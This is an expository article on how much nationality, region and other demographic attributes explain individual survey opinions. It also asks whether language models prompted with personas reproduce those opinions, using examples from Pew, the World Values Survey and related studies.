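# How well demographic attributes predict individual opinions, in surveys and in language-model simulations

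## Group averages, individual opinions and simulated respondents

Opinion surveys record what people think, along with demographic attributes such as nationality, ethnic group, religion, region, age, sex, education and income. Researchers use these attributes to compare groups. Average opinion often differs between groups, while people within the same group still disagree with one another. Recently, researchers have also given demographic attributes to language models and had the models answer surveys in place of people.

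In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether most people can be trusted or most people can't. In Spain 57% said most people can be trusted and 41% said they can't, according to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). In Italy the shares were 43% and 56%. Spaniards were more trusting on average, but more than 40% of people in each country gave the answer that most people in the other country chose.

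If we pair a random Spaniard with a random Italian, there is about a 32% chance that the Spaniard trusts people and the Italian doesn't, as the averages would suggest. There is about an 18% chance that the Italian trusts people and the Spaniard doesn't, and a 47% chance that they give the same answer. In a group that is half Spanish and half Italian, guessing "can be trusted" for everyone is right for 50% of people. Guessing the majority answer in each person's country is right for between 56% and 57%.

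Other pairs of countries differ much more. The Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that 83% of people in Sweden say most people can be trusted, compared with 14% in Turkey, so the same guessing rule would be right for more than eight people in ten. How much nationality helps also depends on the question. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, found that 93% of Indonesians and 39% of Americans consider homosexuality morally wrong, while 92% of Indonesians and 90% of Americans say the same of extramarital affairs. Knowing whether someone is Indonesian or American therefore helps a great deal in predicting their view of homosexuality but hardly at all in predicting their view of affairs.

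How well does a person's group predict their opinion, and does a language model predict it better when told the group? The answers matter for value aggregation, which means combining many people's values or preferences into one ranking, decision or target. Researchers may be tempted to use group labels in place of people's own answers because the labels are cheaper to collect.

### What an attitude survey records

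In an attitude survey, researchers choose a sample of people to represent a larger population and ask them all the same questions in the same words. Respondents usually pick from a short list of answers. Their demographic attributes are also survey answers, and often coarse ones, because analysts sort them into categories. For example, the Pew Research Center sorts education levels into an international classification to compare countries, and reports separately only on religious groups with enough respondents to analyse.

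The survey method also affects the recorded answers. In 2024, Polish respondents answered the trust question in two parallel surveys, one face to face and one by telephone. According to the Pew Research Center, 48% in both surveys said that most people can be trusted. But 5% of the face-to-face sample gave no answer, compared with 1% of the telephone sample, and the share saying that people can't be trusted was 47% face to face and 51% by telephone. A gap of three or four points between two countries that use different methods may therefore reflect little or no difference in trust.

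Three academic surveys recur in research on demographic prediction:

- The World Values Survey has put a standardized questionnaire to representative national samples since 1981. Its eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page counts over 120 countries across all the waves.
- The European Social Survey, established in 2001, measures attitudes, beliefs and behaviour in more than thirty nations every two years. Respondents originally spoke to an interviewer in person; some now fill in the questionnaire themselves, according to CORS's *European Social Survey*, a Swedish page about the project.
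- The American National Election Studies ask people in the United States about vote choice and partisanship. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, used 5,453 respondents from the 2024 wave to test simulated ones.

The European survey samples new people each round, so it can show how a country changes over time but not whether a particular person has changed their mind.

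Such surveys most directly record opinions. An opinion is a view on one question, such as whether divorce is wrong or whether a country should admit more immigrants. A value is a lasting priority that a person applies across questions, such as putting security ahead of freedom. The European Social Survey's *ESS Prospectus* (2023) lists human values as a core topic, separate from immigration, democracy and social trust.

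People's opinions only loosely indicate their values. Two people may both put the protection of life first and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about what counts as a life. People may also give compatible answers for different reasons. Evans and colleagues found that 25% of Australian adults call gambling morally acceptable and another 43% say it is not a moral issue, so neither group condemns it, but only the first makes a moral judgment. Researchers who want to learn about values therefore need to ask many questions or ask about priorities directly.

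Opinions can also move quickly. The share of Indonesians who say that most people can be trusted rose from 41% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. A whole country's lasting priorities are unlikely to have shifted that far in a year. Slower changes are harder to classify. The share of Kenyans who call divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, which may well reflect a real change in values.

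### The ecological fallacy

Much of what anyone knows about groups comes in the form of averages and percentages, such as the vote in a district or the literacy rate of a state. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a relation that holds between group averages. ("Ecological" here has nothing to do with nature. Sociologists used the word for studies that compare areas.)

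The standard demonstration comes from the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, published in 1950. He took the 1930 census of the United States, which covered some 97 million people aged ten and over, and asked whether immigrants were more or less likely than others to be illiterate. Among the foreign-born, 1.3 million out of 13.2 million could not read and write, or about 10%. Among the native-born it was 2.6 million out of 84 million, about 3%. Foreign birth and illiteracy therefore go together, weakly, with a correlation of +.118. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the two things have no linear relation.)

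Robinson then compared states instead of individuals, correlating the percentage of residents who were foreign-born with the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation was now −.526, meaning that states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy. He did the same for race and illiteracy, and found that the state-level correlation had the same sign as the individual-level one but a very different size.

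| Correlation with illiteracy, 1930 | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | +.118 | −.526 | −.619 |
| Being Black | +.203 | +.773 | +.946 |

Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate, so someone with only the state percentages would have wrongly concluded that immigrants read better than natives. In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state data and that the state-level correlation of −.526 should be about −.46. The corrected correlation is still negative, so his argument is unaffected.

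A correlation between areas can differ from a correlation between individuals because the individual correlation depends on how many people belong to both groups, and area totals don't determine that number. In New England, for example, the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate people of all races. Given only those totals, the number of illiterate Black residents could have been anywhere from zero to 76,000. The true number was 4,000.

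Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Write *r* for the correlation between individuals, *e* for the correlation between area percentages, and *w* for the average correlation among individuals inside an area. Let *a*² be the share of the first variable's total variance (its spread) that lies between areas, and *b*² the same share for the second. Rearranged, his formula is:

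*r* = *a* · *b* · *e* + √(1 − *a*²) · √(1 − *b*²) · *w*

If a tenth of the variance in each variable lies between areas, this becomes *r* = 0.1*e* + 0.9*w*. Even a perfect correlation between the areas would then add only 0.1 to the correlation between individuals, and the rest would depend on the correlation within areas. A pattern among groups is therefore stronger evidence about individuals when more of the variance lies between groups.

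Larger groups make the problem worse. When Robinson merged the states into nine census divisions, both correlations moved further from zero, and the one for race became nearly perfect. The individuals were the same, but averaging over larger areas hid more of the differences among them.

Robinson made the problem famous, but others had noticed it earlier. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, cites a note from Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described it in 1939, and that the name "ecological fallacy" dates from a 1958 article by Selvin. The problem persists because individual records are often unavailable. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) gives the examples of consumer purchases, which economists may see only as totals for regional markets, and health outcomes, which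 agencies publish by census area to protect privacy. Statisticians have long tried to recover individual relations from such totals, but this requires extra assumptions.

The same mistake is easy to make with opinion data. The Pew Research Center found that a median of 59% of adults across 16 high-income countries say most people can be trusted, compared with 27% across nine middle-income countries. These national figures cannot show whether richer people are more trusting than poorer people in the same country. Comparisons within each country show that they are in 12 of the countries, most of them wealthy.

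### Silicon sampling and the persona prompt

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. If the text describes a woman of 34 who lives in Seville and left school at 18, then gives a survey question and its permitted answers, a likely continuation is one of those answers. The part of the text that tells the model whom to answer as is called a persona prompt, and a longer version in full sentences is called a backstory. Silicon sampling means repeating this for many described people and treating the answers as if they came from a sample of human respondents. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to take a set of personas, call the model once for each answer, and total the answers to produce an estimate for the population. Kumagae and Kaneko list several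 typical uses, including estimating how opinion divides, testing a questionnaire before giving it to real people, and exploring the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit.

Simulated answers can be judged by aggregate recovery, which is how well they match a group's averages, and by individual recovery, which is how well they match the particular people described in the prompts. The two can differ widely, as the trust question shows. A model that is given only nationality and answers "can be trusted" for every Spaniard will match 57% of real Spaniards, the best possible result with that information, but its simulated Spain is 100% trusting. A model that assigns answers at random in the true Spanish proportions gets the national figure right but matches individual Spaniards only about 49% of the time. Good performance on one measure is therefore no evidence of good performance on the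 other.

A language model can give the same answer every time it simulates a particular persona. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 combinations of a persona and a survey question, and asked each one 50 times. For 57 of the 100, all 50 answers were the same. One real person might well be as consistent, but a persona with six attributes describes thousands of people, who do not all agree. A model that always picks one answer for them removes their disagreement from the sample.

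Even if a simulation got the proportions right for each question, it could still fail to reproduce the combinations of answers that real people give. Kumagae and Kaneko compared whole sets of answers, up to 100 questions per respondent, from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They measured how far each human respondent was from the nearest simulated one. For all six models in their main test, this distance was greater than the distance to the nearest person in another human sample. The models even did worse than a crude generator that drew each answer from the human percentages, independently of the other answers. That generator had an advantage, however, because the researchers had fitted it to the same respondents it was meant to resemble.

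## How explanatory power is measured

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question about a policy, and 60% of group A favour it compared with 40% of group B. Knowing a person's group helps predict their answer. To measure how much, researchers compare the difference between the groups with the total spread of answers.

### Splitting the variance

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and half of the respondents say yes, the average answer is 0.5. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Every answer is 0.5 away from the mean, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25.

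Replacing each person's answer with their group's average gives 0.6 for everyone in group A and 0.4 for everyone in group B. Both are 0.1 away from the overall mean, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The within-group variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and their own group's average. In group A, 60% of people are 0.4 above the average and 40% are 0.6 below it, which gives 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In group B, 40% are 0.6 above and 60% are 0.4 below, which also gives 0.24.

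The two parts always add up to the total, in this case 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. A person's distance from the overall mean is their distance from their group's mean plus the group mean's distance from the overall mean. Squaring that sum and averaging over everyone gives the two variances plus a cross term, which is zero because distances from a group's own mean sum to zero within the group.

The share of variance explained is the between-group part divided by the total, or 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%. It is called R² in a regression and eta squared in a comparison of group means. The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the answers of two people drawn at random from the same group. When the groups are large, all three measures give the same figure. The other 96% includes everything the group label leaves out, such as people's other attributes, their experiences and inconsistency in how they answer.

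With a gap of 20 percentage points, the label explains only 4% of the variance because variance is based on squared distances. The correlation between label and answer is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2, and doubling the gap to 70% against 30% would quadruple the share of variance explained to 16%. Guessing "yes" for everyone in group A and "no" for everyone in group B is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the label, so the label removes a fifth of the wrong guesses.

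Accuracy can mislead in the other direction. If 90% of group A and 70% of group B favour the policy, the gap is still 20 points, and the share of variance explained rises to 0.01 / 0.16, or about 6%. But the best guess is now "yes" for everyone, which is right 80% of the time with or without the label. A label improves a yes-or-no guess only when the groups have different majorities.

### The cultural fixation index

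The cultural fixation index averages the share explained across all the questions in a survey, since the share differs from one question to the next. Population geneticists developed the original index to measure how much populations differ in their gene variants. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the World Values Survey by treating each question as a location in the genome and each answer as a variant.

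One way to calculate it uses pairs of people. Let *H*ₜ be the chance that two people drawn at random from the whole population give different answers, and *H*₉ the chance that two people from the same group do. Then:

index = (*H*ₜ − *H*₉) / *H*ₜ

In the example, two people from the whole population disagree 50% of the time, and two people from the same group disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The index is therefore (0.50 − 0.48) / 0.50 = 4%, the same as the share of variance. The index also works for questions with several unordered answers, such as which political goal matters most, where an average would be meaningless.

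Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, illustrate the two extremes with a question about whether children should be obedient. If two-thirds of the Amhara and two-thirds of the Oromo, two Ethiopian peoples, say that they should, the index is zero. If all the Amhara and none of the Oromo say so, it is one. (Across ethnic groups within real countries, they found an average of 0.012.)

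A published index for a pair of countries may be as much as twice the share of variance explained. For questions with fixed answer categories, Muthukrishna and colleagues also give a formula that divides the variance among *s* groups by *s* − 1 instead of *s*. With two groups this doubles the result, so the 60/40 example gives 8%, and two groups in complete disagreement would score 2 on an index whose maximum should be 1.

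The researchers also merged similar answers before the analysis, such as "very important" with "rather important" and "strongly agree" with "agree", because people in some societies pick the ends of a scale more readily than people in others. Merging removes differences of degree, so two countries that both lean liberal look alike even if one leans much further.

### Overlap between groups

When survey answers run along a scale, researchers often state the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. (A standard deviation here is the square root of the variance within each group.) Psychologists write this gap as *d*. If both groups follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, *d* determines every other measure.

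Put the two group means at *d*/2 above and below the overall mean. The between-group variance is then *d*²/4, the within-group variance is 1, and the share explained is:

share = (*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4) = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

For *d* = 0.5 this is 0.25 / 4.25, or 5.9%.

The overlap is the area that the two bell curves share. Curves of equal height and width cross halfway between their means, and the overlap is made up of each curve's tail beyond that point. Each tail has an area of Φ(−*d*/2), so the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. For *d* = 0.5, the overlap is about 80%.

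| Gap between means (*d*) | Overlap | Share of variance explained | Correct guesses from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1.0% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5.9% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 13.8% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 32% | 50% | 84% |

The last column shows how accurately one can guess, using only the group label, whether a person is above or below the overall midpoint. By convention, psychologists call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a gap of 0.8, more than 85% of the variance is within the groups. The variance between groups doesn't equal the variance within them until the gap reaches two standard deviations.

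The 60/40 example corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups. If everyone above the midpoint says yes and everyone below it says no, about 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. The share explained falls from 5.9% to about 4% because yes-or-no answers don't record how strongly people feel.

An overlap of 80% means that two groups' distributions of answers have 80% of their area in common, not that 80% of people agree with each other. People can disagree widely within both groups even when the overlap is 100%, as when each group is split evenly over a policy.

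### Statistical significance and prediction

A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce in samples of that size. Whether a difference is significant depends on the number of respondents as well as on the size of the gap. For two equal groups with *N* people in total, the usual test statistic *t*, which is the gap divided by its standard error, follows approximately:

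*t*² = *N* · R² / (1 − R²)

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *t* is above about 2. Suppose 51% of one group and 49% of another favour a policy, with 10,000 people in each. Group membership explains only 0.04% of the variance in opinion, but *t* is about 2.8, so the difference is clearly significant. Guessing a person's opinion from their group would be right 51% of the time. A larger sample would make researchers more certain that the gap exists, but it would not make these guesses more accurate.

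*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares trust in science among 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis in the World Values Survey. The Yemenis trusted science more, and the difference was statistically significant (*t* = 12.86, *p* < 0.0001). The gap was 0.51 standard deviations, so the two groups' responses still overlapped by 80%. With groups of equal size, nationality would explain about 6% of the variance.

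Chance can also inflate the share explained. If 1,000 people are randomly assigned to 50 groups of 20, the group averages will differ a little by luck, and the expected share explained is 49/999, or 4.9%. That is more than in the 60/40 example, where the groups really do differ.

Researchers measure out-of-sample accuracy by deriving a prediction rule from some respondents and counting how often it is right for the others. Meaningless labels give no advantage in this test, because chance patterns in the first group don't carry over to the second. The accuracy should then be compared with the base rate, which is the share of respondents who gave the most common answer. An accuracy of 60% is an improvement if that share is 50%, but not if it is 60%.

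### Noise in people's answers

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. They sometimes misread the question, choose between two answers that fit equally well, or feel differently that day. No group label can predict this variation, so it limits how much of the total variance in answers demographic attributes can explain.

Suppose everyone in the 60/40 example has a settled view but reports the opposite one time in ten. Someone who knew every person's settled view would predict 90% of the answers correctly, which is the best possible accuracy. If the researchers asked everyone again, 82% would give the same answer as before (0.9² + 0.1²). Test-retest consistency is therefore not a strict upper limit on accuracy, because it compares two noisy answers, whereas an ideal prediction contains no noise.

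In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated them two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so knowledge about a particular person could add about 20 percentage points of accuracy. A language model that received only demographic profiles was right 60.4% of the time, achieving about a twentieth of that possible improvement. Consistency averaged a similar 81.7% across 17 repeated tasks in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people.

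For answers on a scale, researchers usually treat each answer as a true value plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true values. If true values stay the same and the errors on two occasions are unrelated, reliability equals the correlation between people's first and second answers. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports about 0.67 for single questions that ask people to evaluate their lives, with at least two weeks between interviews, and about 0.80 for a measure that combines several questions.

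Random error multiplies the share explained by the reliability. On a numerical scale, errors leave the group averages roughly where they were but add to the spread within each group. On a yes-or-no question, they pull both groups towards an even split. To estimate what a label would explain without the noise, divide by the reliability:

corrected share = observed share / reliability

This is a special case of a correction by the psychologist Charles Spearman, which divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here one measure is the group label, whose reliability is close to 1.

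In the 60/40 example, the chance of a wrong report is one in ten and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.64, so the corrected share is 4% / 0.64 = 6.25%. As a check, if 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B really favour the policy, and one person in ten reports the opposite, the survey records 60% and 40%. The between-group variance of the settled views is 0.125², which is 6.25% of the total variance of 0.25.

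Survey answers about opinions are generally less reliable than answers about facts. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) analysed household surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly in seven countries. Reliability was about 0.94 for factual questions, such as the number of people in the household, and about 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with life. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* found that 45% of 293 core items had a reliability of at least 0.70. Fifteen items fell below 0.40, most of them about racial stereotypes or about racial and gender discrimination.

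Correcting for measurement noise raises the share of variance that demographic attributes explain, but the share usually remains small. With a reliability of 0.77, an observed share of 5.9% becomes 7.7%. Even with a reliability of 0.40, it becomes about 15%, which leaves 85% of the variance in settled views within groups. The corrected figure describes settled views, which nobody observes directly. The uncorrected figure is the better one for predicting what people will answer next week, because those answers will also contain noise.

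The correction also depends on a good estimate of reliability. Repeated interviews overstate reliability when people remember their earlier answers and understate it when people have changed their minds. Three or more interviews help to separate change from noise, because noise reduces agreement equally between any two interviews, while lasting changes accumulate and reduce it more between interviews further apart. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* applied this approach to 183 attitude and behaviour items from the General Social Survey and found that most of the observed change was short-term movement or measurement error rather than lasting change.

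Reliability also differs between countries. Antoun and Cernat found averages of about 0.85 in South Korea and Russia and 0.94 in the United States. The same attribute could appear to explain less in one country than in another only because people there answered less consistently. The surveys also differed in language, interview method and sampling, so the differences in reliability may not be cultural.

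### Guessing the group from many answers

One can also predict a person's group from their answers. With one question, this is no easier than predicting the answer from the group. In the 60/40 example, 60% of the people who say yes belong to group A, so both kinds of guess are right 60% of the time.

A person's group quickly becomes easier to guess as the number of questions grows. Suppose there are 50 independent questions, and on each one 60% of group A and 40% of group B say yes. Members of group A say yes to 30 questions on average and members of group B to 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in each group. Guessing group A for anyone with more than 25 yeses, group B for anyone with fewer, and tossing a coin at exactly 25 is right about 92% of the time.

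The general rule follows from averaging. Take *k* independent questions on which the groups differ by *d* standard deviations, and average each person's answers. The gap between the group means is still *d*, but the standard deviation of the averages within each group shrinks to 1/√*k*. Measured in the new standard deviations, the gap has grown to *d*√*k*, and the accuracy of the best guess is:

accuracy = Φ(*d*√*k* / 2)

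With *d* = 0.5, one question gives 60%, ten give 79% and 50 give 96%.

Answers to real survey questions are correlated. Someone who attends religious services every week probably also says that religion is important, so the second answer adds less information than the first. Suppose every pair of the 50 questions has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and the groups differ in the same direction on all of them. The 50 questions then give only as much information as about eight independent ones, and accuracy falls from 96% to 77%. But a good classifier can do better than this when group differences go against the usual pattern of correlations.

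Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, did the reverse, predicting people's country from their survey answers. They used the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, with about 79,700 respondents from 60 countries. They took two countries at a time and trimmed the larger sample to match the smaller, so that the base rate was 50%. They trained a classifier on three-quarters of the respondents and tested it on the rest. The classifier combined many small decision trees, each of which sorts people by their answers to a few questions.

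The classifier used up to 189 questions to tell Americans apart from respondents in each of 59 other countries. Its accuracy averaged 95.5% and ranged from 89.8% to 99.3% depending on the country. The average was 97.8% when China replaced the United States as the comparison country. Each test was a choice between two countries, and picking the right country out of 60 would be harder.

Liew and colleagues also tried a much shorter list of ten questions about personal values, such as the importance of being rich, being creative or following tradition. Accuracy was 73% for the United States versus Japan, 75% for the United States versus China, and 82% for Japan versus China. By the formula above, moderate differences between countries, of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations on each question, would be enough to produce these results if the ten questions were independent.

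The longer list relied partly on large differences in single questions. In 51% of the comparisons with the United States, the most useful question was whether the respondent had ever signed a petition. In 32% of the comparisons with China, it was whether they believed in God. Signing a petition is a behavior that depends on the political system as well as on opinion, so the 95.5% figure partly reflects how people live.

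### Translation, response style and fieldwork

A classifier uses any regular difference between two sets of answers, whatever its cause. If a translator chooses a slightly stronger word for "important", everyone who reads that version may give slightly lower ratings. People in one country may agree more readily with any statement, and interviewers there may work differently. Testing on new respondents doesn't remove these effects, because those respondents read the same translation and met the same interviewers as the people in the training data.

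Differences in fieldwork can add up across questions just as real differences in opinion do. The two Polish surveys on trust mentioned earlier, one face to face and one by telephone, differed by four percentage points in the share saying that people can't be trusted, or about 0.08 standard deviations on a yes-or-no question. If two countries had identical opinions but fieldwork shifted the answers to each of 189 independent questions by that much, a classifier could identify a respondent's country about 71% of the time. With a shift of 0.25 standard deviations on every question, it could do so 95.5% of the time. These estimates are rough, because real artefacts would vary from question to question, and if the questions were correlated, larger shifts would be needed to reach the same accuracy.

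Liew and colleagues used only questions that at least 70% of respondents in both countries had answered, because a question left blank throughout one country would identify that country perfectly. For the long list, they merged degrees of agreement, as Muthukrishna and colleagues had done. This removes differences in how readily people choose the ends of a scale, but not a general tendency to agree or to choose the midpoint. For the ten value questions, they subtracted each person's average from their answers, so that someone who rates everything highly no longer stands out. Accuracy was still 73% to 82% after that adjustment.

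Translation is also unlikely to be the main cause. Most people in New Zealand and the United States speak English, and New Zealand was among the countries closest to the United States, yet accuracy was at least 89.8% for every country. Differences in fieldwork could still have contributed to the result for New Zealand. The most useful questions also plausibly reflect real differences between countries. For example, belief in God separates China from most countries, and separate estimates of religious affiliation show that about half of China's population has no religion.

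The accuracies correlated at 0.76 with the fixation index for distance from the United States. This is weaker support than it seems because both measures come from the World Values Survey, so an error in the survey would affect both. A better test would be to train the classifier on one survey and apply it to another with different translators and interviewers. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to treat the 95.5% accuracy as mostly real but somewhat too high.

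Even if a classifier could identify everyone's country perfectly from their answers, country could still be a poor predictor of each answer. The classifier can combine 50 answers to guess one label, but the label is only a single clue to each answer. In the 60/40 example, someone who knows for certain that a person belongs to group A can still guess each answer correctly only 60% of the time. Egypt was the country furthest from the United States on the fixation index, at 0.234, and Liew and colleagues list it among the countries whose respondents were easiest to tell from Americans. Yet on the average question, at least three-quarters of the variance was within the two countries rather than between them.

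## Nationality and region

Liew and colleagues combined many survey answers from each person and could usually tell which of two countries the person came from. But nationality explains only about a tenth of the variance in a typical measure of values or preferences. The share is smaller for personality traits and much larger for attitudes to sexuality. Regions within a country can also differ, and they differ far more in India than in the United States.

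### The share of variance between countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment) among 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. The data came from questions added to the 2012 Gallup World Poll, an annual international survey.

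Several of the questions had people choose between specific options. To measure patience, the interviewer offered an imaginary payment today or a larger one in 12 months, then raised or lowered the later payment depending on the answer. Five of these choices narrowed down how much extra money the person wanted for waiting a year. The researchers had selected the questions that best predicted people's choices in experiments with real stakes.

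Country explained an average of about 10% of the variance across six traits: 13.5% in patience, 12.3% in altruism, 12.0% in positive reciprocity, 9.0% in risk taking, 8.2% in trust and 7.0% in negative reciprocity. Most national averages still differed from each other. Depending on the trait, between 78% and 83% of the 2,850 pairs of countries differed significantly at the 1% level.

If nationality explains 10% of the variance in patience, it improves predictions about individuals very little. Guessing a person's patience from their national average leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. The typical error is proportional to the square root of 0.9, about 0.95, so it is only about 5% smaller than the error from guessing the world average for everyone. A persona prompt that gives only a country has the same limit.

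Hanel and colleagues, who compared trust in science in the United States and Yemen, found a similar result across the World Values Survey. They used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to build 22 measures, including ten personal values, moral attitudes, trust, and left-right political position. They compared every pair of countries, and also compared people by sex, age, education, income and religious denomination. Across all six groupings, the answers of two groups overlapped by 93% on average. The average overlap was lowest between countries, at 84%, followed by religious denominations at about 90%, and was 96% or 97% for the other groupings. They reached similar conclusions with a separate dataset of 54,082 people in 29 European countries.

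The average gap between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If national averages follow a bell curve, we can convert this gap into a share of variance. The average gap between two random draws from a bell curve is 2/√π times its standard deviation, so the national averages have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Squaring this gives a between-country variance of 0.12, compared with 1 within countries. Nationality therefore explains 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%, of the total variance, which is close to the average that Falk and colleagues found.

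*Differences in work values* (2014) puts the between-country share slightly higher, at about 15% of the variance. It uses individual answers about the work values in Geert Hofstede's framework, which compares national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far people in different countries agree about the importance of values such as security, achievement and benevolence. They used three datasets that measure values in different ways: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, a representative sample of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Hanel, Maio and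 colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite an estimate that country explains 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals' values.

Country explains even less of the variance in personality. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, analysed answers from 130,602 people in 22 countries to a 120-item questionnaire measuring 30 traits, such as cheerfulness and orderliness. Country explained less than 2% of the variance overall. The share is probably higher in the general population. The participants, whose average age was 28, had all found an English-language personality website and volunteered to take the test, and such people may be more alike across countries than the people around them are. The national averages also correlated at only 0.32 to 0.54 with those from an earlier study of 16 of the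 same countries.

Correcting for noise in people's answers would raise all these shares. According to Falk and colleagues, when the same person answers a single question like theirs twice, the two answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Dividing by 0.5 would double country's share of the variance in patience to 27%. Even with an unusually low correlation of 0.33, the corrected share would be about 41%, so most of the variation would still be within countries.

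National averages can still matter for countries as a whole. Falk and colleagues found that more patient countries tend to be richer, and that income is more strongly related to patience than to trust. Joseph Henrich, a co-author of Muthukrishna's study of cultural distance, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the distributions always overlap, but that differences between places still help explain economic performance and innovation. A small difference across millions of people can affect a country's savings or its number of inventors without revealing much about any one resident.

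### Why the share depends on the question

Hanel and colleagues compared 60 countries and found that the average overlap between countries ranged from 71% to 90%, depending on the measure. By the same rough conversion as before, country explains about 30% of the variance at 71% overlap and about 5% at 90%.

Countries differed most on whether acts such as homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the average was 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands. Answers from the two countries that differed most overlapped by only 6%, so nationality predicts a person's opinion very well for such a pair. But only 274 of the 41,821 comparisons across all measures and groupings had both an overlap below 50% and a gap between the medians of more than half the scale, and all 274 were between countries.

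Countries sometimes differ a lot in how strongly people hold a view but not in which side they take. India and Libya were furthest apart on trust in science, with averages of 6.05 and 8.92 out of 10 and an overlap of 42% in their answers, but the average was above the midpoint in all 60 countries. Answers about domestic violence in Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%. People in Rwanda considered it more justifiable, but their average answer still leaned towards unjustifiable.

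Countries probably differ so much over sexuality because these questions are about particular acts. A country usually has one law on abortion and one on same-sex marriage, and many countries have a dominant religion that teaches about both. People in the same country hear similar messages about what is acceptable, while people elsewhere may hear the opposite.

Countries also differ unusually sharply on religion itself. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, by Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues, combines the World Values Survey with the similar European Values Study to cover up to 117 countries. In one set of questions, respondents said how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in their lives. In another, they said which qualities children should learn, such as independence, hard work and religious faith. The religious items had the highest cultural fixation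 index, even when the researchers compared only countries on the same continent or only people with the same level of education.

Countries differ less on abstract values. Fischer and Schwartz found that people everywhere largely agree that values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships are highly important. Only conformity values, which include obedience and self-discipline, showed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared culture. This fits the explanation above, since families, schools and laws can all set expectations about obedience.

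Differences in measurement also contribute. The measure of sexual morality averages seven questions, which cancels out much of the random error, while the World Values Survey measures each of the ten personal values with only one question. But this is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. If the single questions had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for it would raise country's share of the variance in values from 2–12% to 4–24%, still below the uncorrected 30% for sexual morality.

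### Applying the same value in different ways

People in two countries may consider a value equally important but think it requires different things. In the 2018 study of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, to describe typical situations in which a value matters, including who is there and what they do. The study covered 23 values, such as equality, loyalty and protecting the environment, and each person wrote about four.

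The researchers expected people's surroundings to influence their examples. Someone in north-eastern Brazil, where water is scarce, might associate protecting the environment with saving water. Someone in Wales might think of recycling, because the council collects it. The examples did differ between the three countries in several ways, but they also varied widely within each country.

In a second study, 677 participants read descriptions of behaviours and matched them to values. They could do this even when only people from another country had mentioned the behaviour. This suggests that people in the three countries understand the values in much the same way but think of different examples first.

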